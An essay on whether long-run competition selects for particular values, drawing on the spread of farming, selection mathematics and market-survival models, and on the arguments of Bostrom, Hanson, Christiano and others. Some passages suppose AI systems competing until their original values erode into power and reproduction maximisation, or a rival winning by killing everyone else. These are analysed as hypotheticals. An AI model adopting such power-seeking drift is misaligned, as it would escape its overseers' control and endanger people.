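# Does long-run competition select for particular values?

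## The question and the argument behind it

Evolutionary theorists, economists and philosophers all ask whether long-run competition selects for particular values. The question concerns a world in which many agents compete for a very long time and none of them controls the rest. These agents want different things, some of which help them grow and some of which slow them down. One argument holds that natural selection then determines which values become common, regardless of what anyone would have preferred. Most of the people who debate this study humanity's distant future, though one of their main precedents is about ten thousand years old.

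### How farming spread

The precedent is the change from foraging (hunting and gathering) to farming, which Guive Assadi describes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Center for the Governance of AI. In his account, farming produced more food from the same land, so farming societies grew larger, and when growing populations led farmers and foragers to fight over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. After thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than the people they replaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the transition "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects to the word "mistake" because Stone Age peoples had no means of comparing the two ways of life and choosing one for the whole species.

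Ancient DNA gives fairly clear evidence that farming spread across Europe mainly because farmers displaced foragers, rather than because foragers copied their neighbours. In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) simulated individual farmers and foragers who moved about, mated, competed for food and died. Foragers could also learn farming, and the researchers looked for the rate of learning that best reproduced the mix of ancestry in 618 ancient Europeans. The farming frontier advanced by about a kilometre a year. At that frontier, only about one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year, and learning added roughly half a percent to the speed of the advance. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, also trace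 the start of European farming to migrants from Anatolia and the Aegean, with more mixing between the two populations later.

These results support displacement, but they cannot distinguish conquest from outnumbering. They also do not hold everywhere. LaPolice and colleagues note that in Anatolia itself, local foragers took up farming.

The evidence on health comes mostly from bones. Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, cite a systematic review that found declining height in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. Skeletons also show more signs of slow infections such as tuberculosis. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes the loss of height to famine, a narrower diet and the diseases of settled life. In some regions, however, people stayed as tall as before or grew taller, and *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals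 interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* points to a growing body of research that finds smaller differences between farmers and foragers than older studies suggested. Farmers did not clearly die younger, either. Wells and Stock report life expectancies of 21.6 years for foragers and 24.9 for farmers, a difference that is not statistically significant.

The number of births did rise. One estimate for the Levant, based on cemetery data, is that the average woman went from having 4.5 children to having 10. A population that doubles its births will still fill the land, even if its members grow shorter and sicker.

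Assadi calls a future outcome of this kind an evolutionary future, meaning one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The test is what the dominant actors would have chosen before the process began, if they could have. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied does not qualify, because the parties could have bargained their way to it. Competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as elections, does not qualify either. An evolutionary future can be good or bad.

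The precedent is limited because farming is a practice, and the question here is about values. Showing that competition spreads a value takes further steps. Assadi allows that competition might fix an advantageous set of practices in place indefinitely, or that it might change what the competitors want, so that even a later generation with the power to choose would choose differently.

### The terms, and what selection requires

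A competing entity is anything that persists, grows or makes copies and can lose ground to rivals. Examples include organisms, cultures, firms, states and AI systems. An agent's values are the things its choices tend to bring about for their own sake, rather than only as a means to something else. A baker who works long hours to pay for a daughter's schooling values the daughter's future, while another baker who works the same hours may simply love bread. The two behave alike from the outside, even though their values may differ.

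Fitness is the expected rate at which a type grows in number or resources, relative to its rivals, in a given environment. The environment matters because low-growing weeds beat tall ones on a lawn mown every week but lose to them in a meadow. Selection is the change in a population's make-up caused by differences in fitness between heritable types, as when low weeds slowly fill the mown lawn. Competition is decentralised when no competitor can set the rules for all the others. Traders on an open street compete this way, but shops in a mall do not if one of them owns the building and writes the leases.

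Selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in growth. The members of a population must differ, their offspring, copies or imitators must resemble them, and some variants must grow faster than others because of how they differ. None of these conditions requires DNA, and Fog (2009), in *Towards a universal theory of competition and selection*, compares biology, economics and the study of culture in search of a common framework.

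Selection among genes is the familiar case. Wells and Stock describe experiments on guppies, small fish that live in the mountain streams of Trinidad. Downstream, where predators are common, guppies grow fast and breed early. When researchers moved some of these guppies upstream, away from the predators, their descendants bred later and had fewer but larger offspring, and part of the difference was genetic.

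Cultures also meet the conditions. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes all birth control and regards large families as a divine blessing. The average Hutterite woman has nine children. If most of those children keep the faith, its beliefs spread as the community grows.

Customers and bankruptcy determine which firms survive. *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* argues that entry and exit under competitive pressure will make firms, in aggregate, look as if they are optimising. Of the conditions for selection, inheritance is the doubtful one for firms, since staff leave and new managers do things differently.

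Software does not have this problem. Bostrom considers "uploads", hypothetical computer emulations of human brains. A copy of an upload would be identical to the original and need no childhood, so a population of uploads could double in days or less. Uploads would satisfy all three conditions more fully than any animal does.

### The argument in numbered form

Applied to values, the reasoning runs as follows.

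1. No single agency controls all the competing entities.
2. The entities differ in their values.
3. They pass their values on to their copies, their heirs or their own later selves.
4. Their values affect how fast they grow relative to their rivals.
5. Conditions stay stable for long enough that selection can finish its work.

Therefore, in the long run, the dominant values will be the fittest ones.

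Premises 2 to 4 are the three conditions for selection, restated for values. Under premises 1 and 5, nobody interrupts the process, and the values it favors do not change before selection reaches them. The mathematics of selection determines how long is "long enough".

Bostrom distinguishes two ways a type can lose out to a dominant one. It may run out of resources and die out, or it may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the population and of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. The argument requires only that its share shrink. For example, farmers posed no threat to the foragers of the Andaman Islands before ships could reach them, but foragers had still become a small fraction of humanity.

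In *On Evolved Values* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson applies the same point to individuals. People may decide to pursue their current values rather than try to win the evolutionary game, but they must then accept that tendencies like theirs will become a declining fraction of future behaviour. Spreading something they like is not enough to win. If a person makes the colour purple more common, but purple doesn't help the rest of that person's traits to reproduce, those traits will dwindle and purple will eventually disappear with them.

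The argument took shape over about 25 years. In "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998), Hanson applied it to space, arguing that colonists who use resources for anything except expansion gradually lose out to those who use them only to expand. Bostrom's paper used it against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep leading somewhere desirable because it has so far. He argues only for agnosticism and does not predict disaster. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, drew a hopeful conclusion from similar ideas in "Why Might the Future Be Good?" (2013), while Scott Alexander drew a bleak one in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Assadi then asked what could prevent an evolutionary future. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished races that leave every participant worse off from contests in which some values are inherently less competitive. That December,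 the AI researcher Beren Millidge disputed the bleak conclusion in a talk published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026).

### Where the critics aim

Bostrom and Assadi both take the argument seriously, and both look mainly to premise 1 for a way to avoid its conclusion. Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Assadi adds two alternatives: strong coordination among many powers, and a military advantage for defenders so large that a community could ignore its rivals. Under the second alternative, premise 1 could still hold, but a community that grew more slowly than its rivals would not lose what it had as a result.

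Premise 2 would fail if everyone came to want the same things. Assadi sketches how that could happen, for instance if moral disagreements turn out to be mostly about facts, which better evidence would settle. Agreement would have to be close to complete, though, because even a small minority with fitter values is enough for selection to act on. Bostrom uses this reasoning against the related hope that people might prevent dangerous variants from arising at all. He argues that such variation already exists, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times over and give up leisure if doing so raised their fitness.

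Human history gives some reason to doubt premise 3, since people die and their successors often disagree with them. Assadi expects advanced AI systems to be able to preserve complicated values far more faithfully, and counts this as a reason humanity might choose its future. That follows only if whoever sets the values also keeps rivals in check. If competitors are uncontrolled, faithful copying makes premise 3 more likely to hold, and a slow-growing set of values would lose ground even if it were copied perfectly.

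The most radical objection is to premise 4. Assadi credits it to Carl Shulman, in 2012, and to Christiano's essay of the following year. A group whose values look like a handicap can compete as hard as anyone for now and act on those values once it is safe. If every group can do this, values make no difference to growth, and competition cannot select for particular values. The "strategy-stealing assumption", as it was later called, is that agents with any values can adopt the most competitive strategy, and so lose nothing by having those values. The two bakers are a small example, since they keep the same hours and sell the same bread, and customers therefore cannot select between their motives.

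Assadi raises the main doubt about premise 5. When technology changes quickly, a practice that is an advantage at one stage stops being one at the next, so no practice has time to take over. This may be why so many apparently disadvantageous practices survive today. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. But technological change may eventually slow, and growth in income per head must stop if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth. Selection could then resume, so its apparent absence today is weak evidence about the long run.

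Millidge's quarrel is with the conclusion. "The fittest values" assumes that one set of values is fittest, whatever the others happen to be.

### Three claims that travel together

Writers on this subject often treat three claims as one: that selection decides the outcome, that the outcome is one predictable set of values, and that the outcome is bad. Millidge reads Alexander's essay as making all three. On this reading, competition drives AI systems down to subsistence, strips away their original values, and leaves identical maximisers of power and reproduction in a world without value.

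The five premises, if true, support the claim that selection determines the outcome, but they do not establish that it converges on a single result. Millidge points out that no single super-plankton has taken over, even though plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. Part of the explanation is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. Once a species becomes abundant, others gain by specialising against it. The example shows that fierce selection need not produce uniformity, but it cannot show that values would stay diverse, because plankton, as Millidge grants, have no values.

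Even if long-run competition leads to a single outcome, that outcome might be impossible to predict. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of Christiano's essay, concludes that there is no principled way to put a precise probability on a good future, because too many unknown factors interact.

Whether the outcome would be bad is a further question, and partly a moral one. Christiano thought selection favours caring about the distant future, and he welcomed that. Millidge argues that kindness and friendship exist because cooperation wins contests, so competition might produce them again among AI systems under conditions such as roughly equal power. Bostrom fears a world without consciousness or enjoyment. He answers those who would defer to the winners with the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogen would have proved fitter, but nobody would think its victory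 was good.

Assadi's position lies between these. The present world contains many good things and is in large part a product of evolution, so fitness and goodness may well be related. But they are different properties, and it would be strange to assume that they match perfectly. If the best possible future is many times better than a merely good one, even a fairly close match could leave most of the possible value unrealised.

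## How fast selection changes a mix of values, and when it fails to

The conclusion that the fittest values dominate "in the long run" leaves open how long that takes. In the simplest case, we can calculate the time with one line of arithmetic.

### From one percent to half

Let p be the share of a population that holds some value, w the number of successors each holder leaves per generation, and w̄ the average number across the whole population. The share in the next generation is

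p′ = p·w/w̄

This is the discrete replicator equation. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) uses it to define fitness. The successors can be children, branches of a firm or copies of a program.

Suppose that 1% of agents hold a value that makes them grow 1% faster per generation than everyone else. After one generation, their share has risen from 1% to about 1.01%. Each generation multiplies the ratio of holders to non-holders by 1.01, so going from 1 to 99 to 1 to 1, when holders are half of all agents, takes ln 99 / ln 1.01 generations, or about 462. Reaching 99 to 1, when they are 99%, takes as long again, for a total of about 924 generations.

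The size of the advantage matters much more than the starting share. A value that starts at one in a hundred with an advantage of 0.1% takes about 4,600 generations to reach half. Starting at one in a million only triples that time.

At 25 years each, 462 human generations take about 11,500 years, roughly as long as people have farmed. Uploads that copied themselves once a day would take 15 months. Large advantages change the mix quickly even in humans. If women in one group had nine children each, like the Hutterites in Bostrom's example, while their neighbours had two, and every child kept the group's faith, the group could grow from 1% of a population to half in little more than three generations.

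Fitness enters the equation only as the ratio of w to w̄, so a type can grow in number while its share of the population shrinks. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, imagines two strains of a million individuals each, one 70% fitter than the other. The weaker strain might double while the fitter one reaches 3.4 million. Or, if resources cap the total at two million, the weaker strain might fall to 740,740 while the fitter one rises to 1,259,260. Either way, the fitter strain's share rises from 50% to about 63%. Once the weaker strain has died out under the cap, each survivor on average only replaces itself, so the fitter strain stops growing. Similarly, a world that fitter values had taken over need not grow any faster than the world before it.

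### Selection and transmission in one equation

So far, successors have held exactly the values of their predecessors. George Price's equation, from the early 1970s, drops that assumption:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z measures how strongly an agent holds a value, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average z from one generation to the next. Cov(w, z), the covariance between fitness and the value, represents selection. It is positive when agents who hold the value more strongly leave more successors. E(wΔz) represents change during transmission. It is the average difference between an agent's value and that of its successors, weighted by how many successors the agent leaves. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) calls the two terms selection bias and transmission bias.

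The covariance and transmission terms can cancel. Suppose half of a population belongs to a strict faith (z = 1) and half does not (z = 0). Counting one parent per child, each believer has three children and each non-believer has two, so w̄ is 2.5. The covariance is 0.25, and dividing it by w̄ gives a rise of 0.1. If every child keeps its parent's outlook, believers therefore make up 60% of the next generation. Now suppose one in six of the believers' children leaves the faith and nobody joins. The transmission term becomes −0.25, which cancels the covariance, and the faith stays at exactly 50% even though believers have 50% more children than non-believers. How reliably heirs and copies keep their values can therefore matter as much as how fast they multiply.

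The transmission term is a remainder. Frank stresses that it covers everything outside selection, including lightning strikes and new sources of food. Critics have called the equation a tautology, and one group compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win, you have to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank, who has himself called the equation a "mathematical tautology", replies that much of mathematics restates the same thing in a more useful form.

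He also grants that the equation, in its general form, lacks the information to follow a population through several rounds of selection. Someone has to supply the fitnesses and transmission changes afresh for each generation. For the long-run argument, this means the equation shows only that selection pushes a value that covaries with fitness in the current generation. Whether selection keeps pushing in the same direction for 900 generations depends on premise 5, the stability of the environment, which mathematics alone cannot establish.

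### When chance outweighs an advantage

In a finite population, luck also changes the mix. Biologists have a standard formula, which *Noise-induced stabilization and fixation in fluctuating environment* sets out, for the probability that n holders of a trait with advantage s eventually take over a population of N:

(1 − e^(−sn)) / (1 − e^(−sN))

A single newcomer with no advantage takes over with probability 1/N. In a population of a million, a 1% advantage raises that probability to about 1%, roughly ten thousand times the neutral chance. Most such newcomers still fail, many of them right away. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* puts the chance of losing a mildly advantageous mutant in the first generation at about 37%. Once a value with a 1% advantage has 500 holders, however, the formula gives it a better than 99% chance of taking over. If people keep reinventing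 the value, about 70 independent starts are enough for better than even odds.

Selection is less reliable in small populations. As a rule of thumb, chance outweighs an advantage s that is smaller than 1/N, where N is the population size, and selection has almost no effect when s is well below 1/N. In a population of 50, a 1% advantage raises a single newcomer's chance of taking over only from 2% to about 2.5%.

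That hurdle is trivial for bacteria or software, but it may not be for some of the entities in the argument. It would be around half a percent per generation of states if about 200 states were competing, and 20% if only five great powers were. The comparison is rough, because a state can grow without splitting into two and its growth averages over the luck of millions of people. Still, if the long-run competitors are a handful of blocs, the accidents of a few wars could matter more than a modest difference in how well their values suit them to compete.

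A larger population does not always help selection outweigh chance, either. *Asynchronous abundance fluctuations can drive giant genotype frequency fluctuations* analyses two types whose numbers fluctuate out of step with each other. If those fluctuations are strong, the advantage a type needs for selection to outweigh chance can be far above the classical threshold. It then depends mainly on the strength of the fluctuations, and a larger population does not lower it.

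If a trait doesn't affect growth, only chance changes how common it is. Motoo Kimura proposed in the late 1960s that most molecular variation within species is neutral in this way (Casillas and Barbadilla 2017, *Molecular Population Genetics*). If the strategy-stealing assumption held perfectly, values would also be neutral and would drift.

### Averages that mislead

Because growth compounds, a type with a higher average growth rate can still lose to a steadier rival. Suppose one type multiplies its numbers by 1.5 in one generation and by 0.6 in the next, over and over, while its rival's numbers stay constant. The first type's average multiplier is 1.05, but it loses a tenth of its numbers every two generations, since 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9. If the two start with equal numbers, the fluctuating type makes up about a quarter of the population after 20 generations and half a percent after 100.

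The long-run outcome here depends on the geometric mean, the constant factor that would give the same result over time. In this case it is √0.9, or about 0.95. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, approximates it as μ − σ²/2μ, where μ is the ordinary average and σ² the variance. Variability lowers the geometric mean, so a type can make up for a lower average by being steadier.

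*Reproductive Tradeoffs In Uncertain Environments* applies this to culture, starting from the archaeologist Robert Dunnell's idea that apparently wasteful cultural elaboration evolves where conditions are uncertain. A practice that lowers the average number of surviving children can still spread if it makes bad years less bad. Someone who observed it only in good years would wrongly conclude that selection was about to remove it.

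Frank warns, though, that the slogan "selection maximises the geometric mean" misleads as often as it helps. Suppose that in every generation half the holders of a trait, chosen at random, multiply by 1.5 and the rest by 0.6. In a large population the type then multiplies by about 1.05 every generation and beats the steady rival. The same gamble loses when all holders have their good and bad years together, so whether selection favours a taste for risk depends on how correlated the risks are among its holders.

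The speed of the fluctuations matters too. According to *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* (McEnany and Good, 2026), a mutation's success depends on its geometric mean fitness when conditions change faster than selection acts, and on its fitness in the current conditions when they change more slowly than a mutation takes to spread. Between these extremes, in the paper's model of large, fast-adapting populations, a mutation that helps in one environment and hurts in another can be 10 to 100 times more likely to take over than a mutation with the same geometric mean fitness whose effect is constant. A lineage that grows quickly early on has more members in which further useful mutations can arise, and it keeps those mutations after the rapid growth ends.

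Cvijovic, Good and colleagues (2015), in *Fate of a mutation in a fluctuating environment*, had already found that environmental fluctuations can prevent selection from separating mutations that are substantially helpful on average from ones that are substantially harmful. These models describe genes, and the early-boom effect would carry over to values only if a movement that prospered early also picked up unrelated advantages and kept them. That seems plausible for religions and empires, but it is a guess.

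### How stable is stable enough?

The arithmetic above supports Assadi's view that technology now changes too quickly for any practice to take over, but only for practices with a small advantage. A value that parents pass to children, and that gives a 1% edge, would need about as long as farming has existed to go from 1% of the population to half. A group with a fourfold advantage in births needs less than a century, and some technological eras last that long. Rapid change therefore protects values at a small disadvantage much more than values at a large one. The effect also depends on the number of generations in each era, rather than the number of years. If digital minds sped up copying more than they sped up invention, selection could change the mix of values more in each era than it does now, even while technology was changing faster than ever.

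The basic mechanism has some experimental support. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*, grew yeast for 800 generations in constant or changing environments, and fewer beneficial mutations became established in the changing ones. In their model, as the University of Michigan describes it, conditions shift before a beneficial mutation can take over, and the mutation then declines. One reviewer of the draft thought the statistical test was underpowered because it seemed to compare a single changing regime with 12 constant ones, but accepted the general direction of the effect. Another pointed out that the model changes conditions at about the pace at which selection acts, and that slower changes would let beneficial mutations take over.

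So premise 5 needs a long stable period. A workable definition of "stable" is that the ranking of values by long-run growth stays the same for many more generations than a takeover requires. This allows for droughts and recessions, provided that their pattern persists. Stability cannot mean that nothing changes, because rivals are part of the environment. Kokko explains that what the geneticist Ronald Fisher called "environmental deterioration" includes the spread of better competitors. For example, a value that does well among easygoing rivals may do badly once only fierce ones are left.

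Richard Lenski's long-term experiment has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in a nearly constant environment, with the same glucose broth and the same temperature, for tens of thousands of generations. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) reports more than 1,100 competitions with samples from nine of them. All nine became fitter between generations 40,000 and 50,000, and fitter again by 60,000. Their fitness rose by an average of 5.1% over the whole interval, compared with 1.3% predicted by a model in which fitness has a ceiling and 3.9% by a model without one. The populations also remained unequal in fitness, and only one of the original twelve had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the broth.

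Selection evidently continued under constant conditions because new variants kept arriving. Progress slowed, though. On the curve without a ceiling, more than 60% of the improvement over 60,000 generations came in the first 10,000. This suggests a weaker premise for values, that selection can finish sorting those that exist at the start but will settle on a final set only if better variants run out. The results from bacteria don't show whether values are simple enough for that to happen.

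In Assadi's account, stability would let selection resume. The most obvious candidate for that stability is technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has discovered nearly everything useful. Maturity would remove a large source of changing payoffs and give small advantages time to spread. A value with an advantage of one part in a million takes about 4.6 million generations to grow from 1% to 50%, and there is enough time for that if the stagnation lasts for billions of years.

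But competitors whose machines no longer change could still invent new strategies, alliances and institutions, as chess players keep finding new openings under fixed rules. The scale of competition could also change. *Natural selection at multiple scales* (Frank 2024) describes greedy individuals who outcompete their prudent neighbours, while patches of prudent individuals outproduce patches of greedy ones. Greed usually wins because local contests are more frequent. If whole groups began to compete more often, prudence could become the fitter trait without new technology. Maturity therefore makes premise 5 more plausible but does not guarantee it.

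### Is the claim empty?

If "fit" means "successful at spreading", then "the fittest values win" means only that the values that spread are the ones that spread. Philosophers of biology call this the tautology problem. One attempted solution, based on Daniel Dennett's work, is to call an organism fitter if it better solves the design problems set by its environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "design problems" is either a vague metaphor or another way of describing success at spreading, since solving any of these problems serves the same goal of leaving more descendants.

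A better reply defines fitness as a propensity, a view that *Evolvability* credits to Susan Mills and John Beatty, among others. On this view, an organism's fitness is its disposition to leave offspring, and it may actually leave more or fewer than that disposition would suggest. A loaded die tends to land on six even on throws when it lands on two, and the loading explains why sixes come up more often over many throws. In the same way, a fit organism may die in a flood while an unfit one survives by luck.

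This reply works well enough for the argument about values because it makes the claim falsifiable. In a small population, the type with the greater propensity to grow often loses. A technical difficulty remains, since no single number measures that propensity in every case. The type whose growth factor alternates between 1.5 and 0.6 has the higher average but still shrinks, and whether a gamble is worth taking depends on who else is taking it.

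The charge of emptiness is correct if the argument is only that "the fittest values win," because this doesn't specify which values those are. To make a prediction, someone has to say in advance which values make their holders grow, and why, without looking up who grew. A claim that patience wins, or that a desire for descendants wins, has content because it could turn out to be wrong.

### One behaviour, many motives

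Even if we predicted behaviour correctly, we would not know the motives behind it. The number of successors an agent leaves depends on what it does. If two motives always lead to the same acts, as the two bakers' motives do, the agents who hold them are equally fit, and selection cannot change the proportion who hold each.

Hanson allows for this in *On Evolved Values*, where he writes that evolution favours beliefs and values "roughly behaviorally-equivalent" to having accurate beliefs and wanting many descendants relative to rivals. Many combinations of beliefs and values fit this description, because a mistaken belief can make up for a different value. A mother who wants to please God, and thinks large families please him, may have as many children as one who simply wants descendants. Hanson also expects selection to favour pleasing the mob where mobs punish deviance, and seeking the government's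 favour where governments decide who may reproduce. He treats these as means to having descendants, but an agent who valued approval for its own sake would act the same way as long as approval helped it have descendants.

The equivalence holds only in the environments where selection took place. If driving a van starts to pay better than baking, the baker who works for a daughter's schooling changes jobs and the one who loves bread stays, and their fortunes can then differ. When conditions stay the same for a long time, selection has time to settle which behaviour wins, but different motives have few occasions to produce different acts. A population could therefore end up behaving in one way for many different reasons.

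## Whether selection favours wanting descendants or caring about the distant future

Selection may leave a population with many motives for the same behaviour, but Hanson expects one motive to become dominant eventually. In *On Evolved Values*, he predicts that after enough further evolution our descendants will know, directly and abstractly, that they value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing predictions he knows. Christiano expects selection to favour patience, by which he means caring about what happens in the distant future. Both predictions are specific enough to turn out wrong.

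### An explicit wish for descendants

Hanson describes today's human values as "a big mess of opaque habits and desires". Such values can work well in the environment where they evolved. A taste for sugar helps a forager who rarely finds any, but it can make an office worker ill. An agent that knows it wants descendants can work out what to do in a place unlike any its ancestors lived in. Hanson therefore argues that this simple, explicit goal should do better in diverse and changing environments.

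Hanson expects this of artificial descendants as much as biological ones, and of groups as much as individuals. If whole communities or work teams reproduce as units, selection favours valuing the reproduction of the unit and of its parts. If ideas and habits spread together with the people who hold them, the package has to favour the reproduction of all its parts, which is why the person who only makes purple more common loses. Hanson also argues that if building a useful bridge reduces the long-run reproduction of the traits that led someone to build it, such public-spirited acts become rarer in future. He questions whether civilisation is better off with more of them today and fewer later.

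Whether selection favours wanting descendants depends on how traits spread. Celibate clergy have sustained their way of life for many centuries by recruiting other people's children, and a celebrated bridge builder may inspire more imitators than a Hutterite mother has children. Hanson can count recruits and imitators as descendants, because his claim is about genes and culture together. But then "valuing more descendants" includes a monk's wish for novices as well as a mother's wish for babies, and we learn much less from the prediction about what our successors will care about.

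In a note added to the essay, Hanson concedes that there may be many possible equilibria, and that in some of them whoever maximises reproduction might also maximise other values that people hold dear. He doubts that anyone could maintain the conditions for such an equilibrium for long, and adds that the equilibrium itself might drift towards supporting different values.

In most rich countries, women now have fewer than two children on average, too few to keep the population constant without immigration. People in these countries have more food, safety and medical care than almost any of their ancestors. If they valued having descendants above all else, they would use these advantages to have more children.

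*The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) offers a reason why people don't aim directly at having descendants. It was easier for evolution to give humans preferences for things like food, shelter and status than to make them "relentless reproduction calculators". Those preferences led to children in the environments where they evolved, as did the desire for sex until contraception separated sex from births.

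Low fertility shows that selection has not yet produced the explicit desire for descendants that Hanson predicts, even in a species that understands its own evolution. But he would expect this kind of failure when drives that only roughly promote reproduction meet a new environment, and selection has had only a few generations to respond. Suppose 1% of people want large families and have twice as many children as everyone else. If all their children inherit the wish, the group will be half the population in under seven generations, or about 165 years, but if only half inherit it, the group's share will not grow.

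Even a recovery in fertility would not confirm the prediction. A stronger liking for babies or a faith that prizes large families would also raise births, and neither requires anyone to think about descendants in the abstract. A man who valued descendants in the abstract would act differently from one who loves babies. For example, he would donate sperm at every opportunity and would not mind never meeting the children. Selection would favour this goal over a liking for babies only if the environment kept changing in ways that stopped each new drive from producing descendants.

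Hanson's prediction therefore conflicts somewhat with premise 5, the stable environment. When conditions stay the same, selection has time to fit rough drives to them, and an agent that follows its drives cannot lose by miscalculating. His prediction requires lasting variety, such as a wide range of habitats or a steady pattern of upheavals, so that flexible agents do better on average. A civilisation spread over many different places might provide this variety, but one that had stopped changing everywhere probably would not.

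### Christiano's argument for patience

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano argues that selection favours agents who care about the distant future, whether they want descendants or something else from it.

He first denies that evolution favours self-interest as such. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to start by gathering resources as a rival that wants to fill it with copies of itself. This is an early form of the strategy-stealing assumption, and if it holds, selection favours neither agent over the other.

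Selection can, however, distinguish both of these agents from one who doesn't care about the future. If the members of each generation create the next one according to their own values, those who care most about the future will have a disproportionate effect on it. Christiano gives three examples. Patient investors make higher returns and eventually accumulate much of the wealth. People who care more about the future may have more children to influence it. People who care what government looks like in a hundred years will use their political influence to shape it, while others use theirs to win today.

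He concludes that, if selection is efficient, the people with the most influence in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then, and preferences about what happens to oneself will die out. He accepts that something might frustrate selection indefinitely, but calls this dynamic "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future".

The example of children is the weakest of the three, because someone who cares about the year 3000 may reasonably think that a book or an endowment would influence it more reliably than having a child would.

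Christiano offers two reasons why the past does not look like this. The first is that animals, including humans, rarely choose actions by reasoning backwards from a distant goal. They follow drives and rules of thumb that work over short distances and times. An animal without foresight multiplies only if its drives lead it to, so selection has had to favour those drives. He sees something similar in organisations. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that would expand only as a means to something else find it hard to do so without compromising their values.

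The second reason is that values are not passed on reliably. A person who wants to influence the future through children can only make what Christiano calls "very lossy copies", so each generation starts with a new set of values. Similarly, a foundation can grow only by hiring, and its staff gradually pull its aims back towards those of the people it can hire.

Christiano expects both obstacles to disappear if humans build organisations or machines that can plan over long periods and control the values of their successors. In the comments on the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that this assumes humans will build such systems before much more evolution takes place, give them the altruistic values people still have at that point, and make them able to survive against competitors that lack foresight or stable values. Dai pointed out that many researchers preferred designs made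 from a "heuristic soup", and that the stable planners humans could build in time might be too inefficient to compete.

Christiano agreed with part of this. He replied that his argument was about the long run and had not addressed how values might change in the short run, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would handle the problem above 50% but below 90%. He conceded less about competitiveness, writing that a rival that cannot reason about the future seems weak in the long run unless it wins some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else.

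That exception matters because a single irreversible victory would end the contest before patience became an advantage. Neil Crawford's critique for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Should we expect the future to be good*, gives a reason why patient people might be slow to prevent one. People who share Christiano's concern for the future hesitate because they are more sensitive to how much could go wrong, and more aware that they might be mistaken about the consequences of drastic action and about which values they would hold after reflection. Meanwhile, someone with short-term goals may reshape an institution for private advantage and unintentionally change the next century.

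Crawford concludes that we should not be confident that people who care about the long run will have more influence than people who don't. His argument is strongest where drastic and irreversible steps are available. A patient person loses little by being cautious about such steps when influence accumulates slowly, as savings do.

### What markets select for

Economists have worked out the investment case in detail. In their standard models, traders live forever and value consumption in each period at β times its value in the period before, where β is the trader's discount factor. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) work through an example in which traders are equally patient but hold different beliefs. The same reasoning applies to traders who hold the same beliefs but differ in patience. Markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy and sell a claim on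 every possible event. Utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction.

Under these conditions, a trader consumes a fraction 1 − β of wealth each period and invests the rest. Someone with a discount factor of 0.99 consumes 1% and keeps 99%, while someone with 0.98 consumes 2% and keeps 98%. Since their investments earn the same return, the ratio of their wealth after t periods is

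W₁(t)/W₂(t) = (β₁/β₂)ᵗ · W₁(0)/W₂(0)

With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the ratio of the more patient trader's wealth to the other's rises by about 1.02% per period. If the more patient trader starts with 1% of all wealth, they will hold half after ln 99 / ln(0.99/0.98), or about 453 periods. If the other trader's discount factor is 0.95 instead, this takes about 111 periods. The arithmetic is the same as for fitness, with wealth in place of the number of individuals.

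Beliefs matter as well as patience. In complete markets, Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that discount factors and beliefs entirely determine who survives. Attitudes to risk drop out. Their result covers economies whose total resources stay within fixed bounds, and when every trader expects the same fixed odds each period, a single number sums it up:

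survival index = log β − I

The relative entropy, I, measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities, and is zero when the two match. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

The index makes it possible to compare patience with accuracy. Suppose the economy depends on tosses of a fair coin, and the trader with a discount factor of 0.98 knows that it is fair. The trader with a discount factor of 0.99 still wins if they believe the chance of heads is 55%, but loses if they believe it is 60%, with a break-even point of about 57%. So a modest error, repeated every period, can cancel the advantage of saving an extra 1%. But Blume and Easley (2006) point out in *The Market Organism* that a patient trader with wrong beliefs can also displace better-informed ones, and market prices will then reflect the errors.

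Sandroni (2000) found that, in an economy where some traders hold correct expectations, only those traders survive among traders with equal discount factors. Blume and Easley (1992) left out motives and compared rules for saving and investing. The winning rule was the one with the highest expected growth in its user's share of wealth. A trader who saved at the highest rate and divided those savings according to the true probabilities would do best. Someone who followed this rule out of habit, without thinking about the future, would do just as well as someone who followed it to plan for the distant future.

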